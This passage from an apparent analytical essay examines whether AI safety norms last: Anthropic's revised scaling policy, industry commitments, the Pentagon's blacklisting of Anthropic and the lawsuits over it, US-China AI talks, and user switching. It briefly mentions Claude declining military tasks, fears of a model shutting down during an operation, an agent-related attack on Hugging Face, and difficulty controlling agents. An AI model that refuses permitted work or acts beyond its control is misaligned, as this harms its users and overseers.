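Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had made its promise look more binding than it was, and that some people trusted the company less as a result. The stronger charge, that Anthropic broke its promise, is only partly right. Anthropic released no model that it considered too dangerous while the promise was in force, and the policy had always allowed it to withdraw the promise, as it did. But a promise that a company can withdraw whenever it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little protection, so the critics are right that it was worth little.

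Karnofsky is persuasive about distorted judgement, but dropping the promise was not the only remedy. If an outside body decided when a model had crossed a threshold, the company's interest in the answer would matter much less. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them.

His case against pausing while rivals continue is strongest if the main danger is that a careless competitor builds the most powerful AI first. It is weaker if a developer's own experiments are dangerous, as OpenAI's were in the attack on Hugging Face, because pausing prevents that kind of harm whatever competitors do.

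Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. And they think a company that blames a collective problem should lobby harder for regulation. Amodei (2026) partly answered this last criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law that would require testing and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

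### What the theories predicted

A realist would have expected most of this. The promise lasted while it was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that it required little the company would not have done anyway. Anthropic withdrew it when it seemed likely to require more, and what the company kept without conditions was mostly what it had already built. Anthropic made this decision without a competitor forcing it. The company writes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which cautious developers stop while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

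Realists have more difficulty explaining what Anthropic did nine months later. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. It also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, to give itself six more weeks to move technical staff to safety work and improve its security. It would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI for research on future models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, and its policy required none of these steps.

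There are selfish explanations for the six-week delay. Several governments were investigating or suing AI companies, and a reputation for safety helps Anthropic to hire. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, so that those companies will adopt the same practices. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Six weeks is also much shorter than an indefinite pause. Still, anyone who thinks no company will accept a damaging delay before its rivals do has to explain this one.

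Theorists of reciprocity would have predicted that the promise would become conditional, but would probably dislike the conditions. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do so first or if it has a clear lead. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the old policy resembles tit for tat, which begins by cooperating, and the new one resembles a variant that begins by defecting. Two players who use tit for tat cooperate in every round, but two who use the variant never do, because each waits for the other to begin.

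The comparison is too harsh in one respect, since Anthropic still offers some safeguards that competitors can match. But the condition for a joint delay is hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors and, for each, an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence of adequate precautions. It would have that evidence for all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold, which is the verification problem from the repeated game.

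Constructivists would look at how Anthropic justified itself. It published long explanations, kept the old standard as a recommendation for everyone, and had to deal with people who felt misled. This suggests that people expect a developer to honour its safety promises, or at least to give good reasons when it doesn't. The narrower norm, that a company should stop if it cannot make a model safe, has fared worse. Anthropic now treats it as a standard for the industry and will not promise to follow it alone. This challenges the norm's central requirement more seriously than a dispute over whether a particular model had crossed a threshold would.

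### The same condition at OpenAI, and the promise made in Seoul

OpenAI put a similar condition in its safety framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

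The requirement to announce an adjustment is valuable because it gives outsiders something specific to object to. But under conditions of this kind, one careless company could give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards, and OpenAI's decision could then give others a reason to relax theirs. The least careful company would influence the standard for all of them, even though each was following its own policy.

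The companies had made a firmer promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they would not develop or deploy it at all, and the text made no exception for companies with careless rivals.

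Most of the leading developers kept the easier half of this promise by publishing a framework, although xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company judges its own models. Anthropic now says, in version 3.0 of its framework, that it cannot commit alone to the precautions it thinks the industry needs, which fits badly with what it signed in Seoul.

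### Cheap promises and costly ones

Companies' promises to the White House allow a comparison across many more developers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the seven companies that signed in July 2023 and nine that signed later. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

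The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first seven companies, came last with 13. Those seven averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45. The researchers suspect that the first seven's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, much of the compliance would have happened without any promise.

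The study did not measure how burdensome each commitment was, but the results for individual indicators suggest that this affected whether companies kept it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US government. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for all the dangers listed in the commitments. Only Anthropic said it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

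Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which is expensive and slows researchers down. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The average is given as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, and the lower figure fits the individual scores in the paper. Some of the 11 developed few models of their own, and Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so these companies had less to protect.

Cost does not fully explain which promises companies keep. No company met the indicator for helping citizens to understand AI, although a public education programme costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Companies may neglect even a cheap promise if nobody checks whether they kept it, and the White House set up no system for checking any of the promises.

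A company can also score low because it did not disclose something it was doing, and it has the most reason to keep quiet about security. Other scores can be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues therefore want future commitments to specify what evidence would show compliance and to require a public report after six months.

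Broader ratings have also been low. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded eight developers on their safety practices. The best grade was C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades reflect the institute's idea of good practice as well as the companies' own promises, so they are only indirect evidence of whether developers keep those promises.

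### How departures from a standard become normal

A company can also lower its standards without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance after studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until it was considered normal. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold could cause the seals to fail, but managers overruled them. By then the engineers were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

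*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same drift. It identifies four causes from *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false confidence. Information about dangers stays in one part of an organisation, and outside overseers gradually lose their independence. Nobody needs to act in bad faith, and an organisation can follow all its procedures and still fail. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the aviation regulator, and the paper compares this with AI developers that write, run and enforce their own safety frameworks.

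These causes are easy to recognise in AI companies, but that doesn't show that standards are slipping. The three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations with the same problems avoid one. Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence fits their theory but doesn't prove it. Revisions to safety frameworks and the departures of safety researchers could also mean that companies are learning. The researchers propose testing whether revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest normalised deviance.

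They have not yet carried out this test, and Anthropic's record shows how hard the result would be to interpret. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic had also failed to design the tests in one area to provide the safety margin that the policy required, and the next version dropped that requirement. In both cases, Anthropic responded to missing a standard by lowering it, as the theory predicts. But its reasons were that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably, and changes made for those reasons would count as learning. No competitor's move prompted either change.

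Version 3.0 fits the competitive half of the test better, because Anthropic explicitly based it on what competitors might do. But it is a poor example of the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers Vaughan studied did not see that their standard had moved, whereas Anthropic announced and defended its change, and people objected. It would be stronger evidence of normalisation if another developer dropped a comparable promise and nobody objected.

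## Whether norms survive governments that reject them or change course

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's weaker scaling policy took effect, its chief executive went to the Pentagon to defend two other limits, which barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the armed forces to be free to use Claude for anything lawful. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. This time the pressure on a safety norm came from a state, which can punish a company in ways that competitors cannot.

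### The contract and the two excluded uses

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic then built them a special version, Claude Gov, passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work, and in July 2025 won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

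Anthropic's rules for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, the Pentagon could use Claude in foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to comply, because it could not see what military users asked Claude and had no technical means of stopping them.

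In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy location records, and a model could combine them with other data to track the lives of millions of people. Anthropic also said Claude was not yet reliable enough to control autonomous weapons. Better models might remove that objection, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

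In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At the February meeting he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since he would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security in one case and essential to it in the other.

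Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later retreated, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

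The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits when it gave Anthropic clearance, and the $200 million agreement was made during Trump's presidency. A government can therefore reject a norm it once accepted without an election or a change of party.

### The terms rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised these concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order.

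OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but cited existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said those rules would still apply to its models even if the government later relaxed them. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and planned to involve its own security-cleared staff. After public criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

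That judgment came from a competitor and was harsh, since OpenAI did obtain some limits. They were weaker than Anthropic's because they mostly depended on what the law already prohibited, and the Pentagon's lawyers would usually be the first to interpret the law. Anthropic wanted to exclude the two uses even where they were legal.

Anthropic also had less bargaining power because other suppliers were available. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in May that his department had relied on a single AI vendor and would never do so again (Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A realist would expect the limits to lose their effect at this point, because a buyer with several suppliers can choose the least demanding one.

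Anthropic kept the limits, although it says the government's actions cost it billions of dollars in lost business. This is better evidence of a durable norm than most of what developers have done, because the company knew the likely penalty and accepted it. Oddly, Anthropic kept these promises in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. This may be partly because a pause would have held back all its research while rivals continued, whereas the limits put one group of customers at risk and may have attracted others.

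The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from technology trade associations, former military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. These supporters may not all have been defending a norm about weapons. A trade association, for example, could object to the government's conduct because it fears that its own members will be treated the same way.

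### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10, which began as a 2010 measure, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from the military's national security systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies to government purchasing more widely and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

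| | District court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 Act |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No. It could not reach a model after delivery, and distrust of a critic was not enough | Yes. It trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed it |
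| Was the designation retaliation? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Struck down the designation | Left the designation in force |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found very little support for the designation. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic cannot change a model or switch it off once the military has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's only remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press.

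The government's conduct also suggested that it did not fear sabotage. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is good at finding security flaws.

The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that Lin ruled for Anthropic on three grounds, each sufficient by itself: the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it notice and a hearing, and exceeded the statute. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she did not say that the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's terms, and on her reading it was free to choose another supplier.

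In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within his powers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court refused Anthropic's request to require a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made. The majority also pointed to tasks that Claude had declined, though Anthropic had since fixed those problems. Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

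The difference between the statutes explains part of the disagreement. A stubborn American supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "adversary". But the judges also disagreed about motive and about how far to defer to the Pentagon. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It reasoned that financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

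One of the majority's concerns also supports Anthropic. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If it is, the Pentagon has reason to be careful about relying on Claude, and at least as much reason not to let Claude fire weapons without a human decision.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so that it covered any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C.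 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

News reports from late November mention no decision, so Anthropic apparently entered December with one designation struck down and the other still in force. The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. Michael said on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. In remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those exclusions are much wider than the two in the court record, so the sides no longer agreed on which restrictions were in dispute.

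### The case for leaving military limits to elected authority

The government had a better case than it made in its four-page memo. In a democracy, elected civilians decide how the armed forces may fight. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass laws or withhold money, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. A fighter jet's manufacturer does not choose which lawful missions the jet flies. If Anthropic can rule out two uses because it thinks them wrong or unsafe, another supplier could refuse to let its model help defend an ally. People who like Anthropic's limits should ask whether they would accept the same power if a company whose politics they dislike had it.

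Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them for permission to make an exception. That would be unworkable if a commander had minutes to respond to a missile attack. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officers would understandably dislike depending on a supplier that might object next time. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

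Given that concession, the argument justifies ending the contract and finding a supplier with acceptable terms, a change Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. It can also justify keeping Claude out of weapons that contractors build for the Pentagon, since a contractor could pass Anthropic's restrictions on to the military. But it doesn't justify telling the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, or telling contractors to cut every tie with Anthropic.

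The appeal to elected authority is also weaker when the legislature has legislated little. Congress has not passed a general law on autonomous weapons. The main American rule is a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and which a defence secretary can rewrite. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement in military uses of AI, but neither has passed. So in practice, "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision to the department that wants to use the model.

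The government is right that a supplier's terms are a poor permanent place for a limit on warfare, because they apply to one product and the company can change them. A statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and would carry authority that Anthropic lacks. But until Congress passes one, a company's refusal to sell is one of the few outside checks available. In its petition, Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A smaller company that watched this dispute might well decide not to ask for any limits.

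The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may hold the military to the norm that machines should not kill without human judgement. Neither side said that machines should be free to kill without it. The question was who judges compliance, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction between application and validity does not quite cover. A settlement would have answered that question in advance by giving the task to a court, a committee of Congress or the Pentagon itself.

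### From Bletchley to Paris

Trump's second administration rejected some of its predecessor's AI policies long before it quarrelled with Anthropic. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. On the same day, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers as part of its work towards "safe, secure and trustworthy AI".

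Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on frontier AI. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their developers had a particular responsibility to test them. The declaration committed governments to cooperate but required no specific safeguard, which probably explains why such different governments could accept it.

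Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Officials had proposed a permanent rule on regular reporting but had not finalized it when Biden left office. The duty to report therefore rested largely on an order that a new president could revoke alone.

Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about 60 other parties, including China, had accepted. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vance was challenging the importance of safety norms, while Britain wanted the statement to cover one kind of danger more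 fully.

The refusals to sign the Paris statement are weak evidence that governments reject AI safety norms, because the statement said little about catastrophic risks. Amodei, who wanted governments to take those risks seriously, called the summit a missed opportunity. A government could support testing frontier models but dislike the text, or sign it without intending to test anything.

That June, G7 leaders met in Canada and issued a statement about AI and prosperity, much of it about helping small businesses adopt the technology. They now called for "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", dropping the word "safe". But they did not withdraw their 2023 code of conduct. Two months earlier, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had published the first reports from about 20 organisations on how they were following the code. The change in wording shows what leaders wanted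 to emphasise, but on its own it is weak evidence that companies had changed what they did.

### The same work under other names

Britain's AI Safety Institute survived a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Three days after the Paris summit, the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work to focus on crime and national security.

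The American institute had a harder start under its new government. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet he told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test their models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, much the same work the institute had been doing under Biden. The administration's July 2025 AI plan then assigned the centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

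The testing also continued in practice. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the American and British institutes had found in their safeguards, and said they had used the findings to improve those safeguards. The international network of such institutes removed "safety" from its own name that December.

Testing requirements also survived in the rules for the government's own AI. Biden's budget office had required agencies to test and assess systems that could affect people's safety or rights. Trump's budget office replaced those rules in April 2025 but kept the main requirements for what it called "high-impact" AI, including testing before use and human oversight. The rules exempt national security systems, so they would not have settled the dispute over Claude.

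Some of the old policy disappeared. Developers no longer had a federal duty to report their largest training runs, and problems such as discrimination received less attention. California's SB 53 partly replaced the reporting duty. It uses the same computing threshold as Biden's order and makes developers publish some information that they would once have given to the federal government. After the federal government dropped the norm that large developers owe the public an account of their risks, California took it up.

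The practices that survived were mostly ones the new officials had their own reasons to keep. An administration that sees AI as a contest with China wants to know whether a model could help an attacker, whatever it thinks of the word "safety". This fits the realist view that norms last as long as powerful actors gain from them. It also means these practices had not faced a severe challenge, because the tests remained voluntary and could not block a release. If the institute's findings had threatened to delay a leading American model, officials would have had to choose between upholding the testing norm and releasing the model sooner to compete with China.

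### What the dialogue with China produced

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this agreement in its written account of their meeting. The two governments held no further round of the Geneva talks before Trump returned to office.

The subject returned in September 2026, when American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after Xi met Trump in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.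 China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun. He said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Before leaving for China, he said the talks would continue in Shenzhen, where Trump met Xi on 19 November (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

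The main result from Shenzhen was the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. It goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has weaker backing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering major operations. A drone strike on one vehicle falls under the first version but probably not the second. Without an agreed text, each government can follow whichever version suits it.

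Both governments also continued to compete. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China three days before the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes the treasury secretary as saying that the United States "must stay ahead" and that Chinese models were dangerous. At the end of September, Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Such a command could keep humans in charge of its weapons, but it would make any promise about human control harder to keep, because a force that waits for a person to decide may lose to one that doesn't.

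Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, warned VOA that commanders under the pressure of war may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He wants governments to work out now how an AI error might start or prolong a war. The dialogue would be a suitable place to do this, and neither side would have to reveal a model or give up a weapon.

For now, the incident channel is the more promising result. Like the hotline of 1963, it requires little of either government and would be useful to both in an emergency. But it was two months old in November, so it is too early to call it a success or a failure.

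### Which norms depended on who was in office

The governing party changed in the UK in 2024 and in the US in 2025, and the Pentagon changed its policy without a change of party. These are only three cases, but some norms fared better than others.

| Norm | What happened when governments changed course | Dependence on a particular government |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report large training runs to Washington | Trump revoked the order, and California imposed related duties | High at federal level |
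| Government institutes test frontier models | Continued in Britain and the United States under new names and with a narrower focus | Low so far, though the tests remain voluntary |
| Agencies test risky AI before using it themselves | Trump's budget office kept the main requirements | Low, outside national security |
| A supplier may limit military uses of its model | The Pentagon accepted this, then punished it | High |
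| Humans make decisions about lethal force | Presidents of both parties endorsed it, but the Pentagon would not let a supplier enforce it | Low as a principle, high in how anyone applies it |
| The United States and China discuss AI dangers | Talks lapsed after 2024 and resumed in 2026 | The subject survived, but the forum depended on the leaders |

The legal form of a norm explains some of the differences in survival. Biden's reporting duty had the force of law but disappeared in a day, because the next president could revoke it alone. The testing institutes had no power to compel anyone, but they had staff, technical skills and working arrangements with developers that a new government would have had to rebuild. Keohane similarly argues that an existing regime is easier to keep than to replace.

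Agreement on a principle offers less protection than it appears to. Human judgement over lethal force has had official support since 2012, longer than any other norm in the table. Trump endorsed it in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the next day Michael explained on television why a company that had tried to write it into a contract was still a supply chain risk.

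## Whether users uphold safety norms

In the days after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Users have the least say in writing safety norms, but they can affect whether the norms last. A provider's rules have little effect if users ignore them, and a provider has more reason to keep a costly promise if breaking it would drive customers away.

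### Following rules, evading them and choosing providers

Individuals, businesses and public bodies differ mainly in what they can demand of AI providers. An individual accepts the provider's terms or goes without. A large business or a public body can negotiate some of them, and a powerful public body can punish a supplier that refuses, as the Pentagon did.

Any user can follow a provider's rules, evade them, or reward or punish providers by choosing which ones to use. Most people never want anything the rules forbid, so high compliance is weak evidence that users support a norm. Evasion ranges from disguising a forbidden request to getting around an account ban.

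Many people evidently support rules for AI in general but ignore those that slow them down, including their employers' rules. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, yet almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted breaking their employer's policies, for example by putting company information into public chatbots.

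### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a company gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit costs the company money without showing it what went wrong. Through voice, customers explain the problem, but a company can ignore complaints from people who will never leave. Loyalty keeps some customers from leaving at once, which gives their complaints time to work.

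Switching to another product works best against faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves, such as slow answers. It is a weak sanction when the harm falls on others. If a developer skips a test and its model later helps a criminal attack a hospital, the patients suffer whether or not they ever used the model. A subscriber who leaves in protest gives up saved conversations and perhaps a better product, and one departure hardly changes the risk to anyone.

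Customers also can't punish safety lapses they don't know about, and few can tell from using a chatbot how thoroughly its developer tested it. Digiday's *In graphic detail* points out that the public flocked to Anthropic the same week the company dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon was widely reported, while the change to the promise was in a long policy document.

Hirschman noticed another weakness. If every company in a market has the same fault, unhappy customers may switch from one to another, and each company gains about as many as it loses. This could happen in AI if all the leading developers had trouble controlling their agents, as OpenAI's spokesman suggested.

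### How many people left ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on Friday 27 February 2026. The next day, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the Friday, according to estimates from the data firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). One-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13 per cent that day, but it was only 2 per cent lower than in the previous week, so part of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull.

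These percentages don't show how many people left, and there is no reliable count. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the figure included people who had only pledged to quit ChatGPT or had shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

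The evidence on paying customers is better. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used e-mailed receipts to follow 40,857 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 per cent were still active. About a fifth had left for all reasons combined, including price and boredom, though the firm may have missed some cancellations.

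Most who left ChatGPT in protest seem to have gone to Claude, whose American downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday. Among the 2,439 people in YipitData's panel who were already paying for both services, 24.7 per cent had kept only Claude by June and 5 per cent only ChatGPT. But they had chosen Claude before the dispute, so many may have preferred it anyway.

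### How long the effect lasted

The rush to leave ChatGPT lasted a few weeks. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, reports that American uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about 200 per cent above the app's average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. But Similarweb, another data firm, estimated that ChatGPT was ahead on 1 March, with 312,210 downloads to Claude's 185,510.

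Claude kept much of what it had gained. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* gives estimates from the data firm Apptopia:

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's monthly downloads in the United States | Almost 670,000 | 7.42 million | 3.26 million |
| Claude's share of daily users of AI apps | 1.4% | not given | 14.9% |
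| ChatGPT's share of daily users of AI apps | 41.8% | not given | 30.7% |

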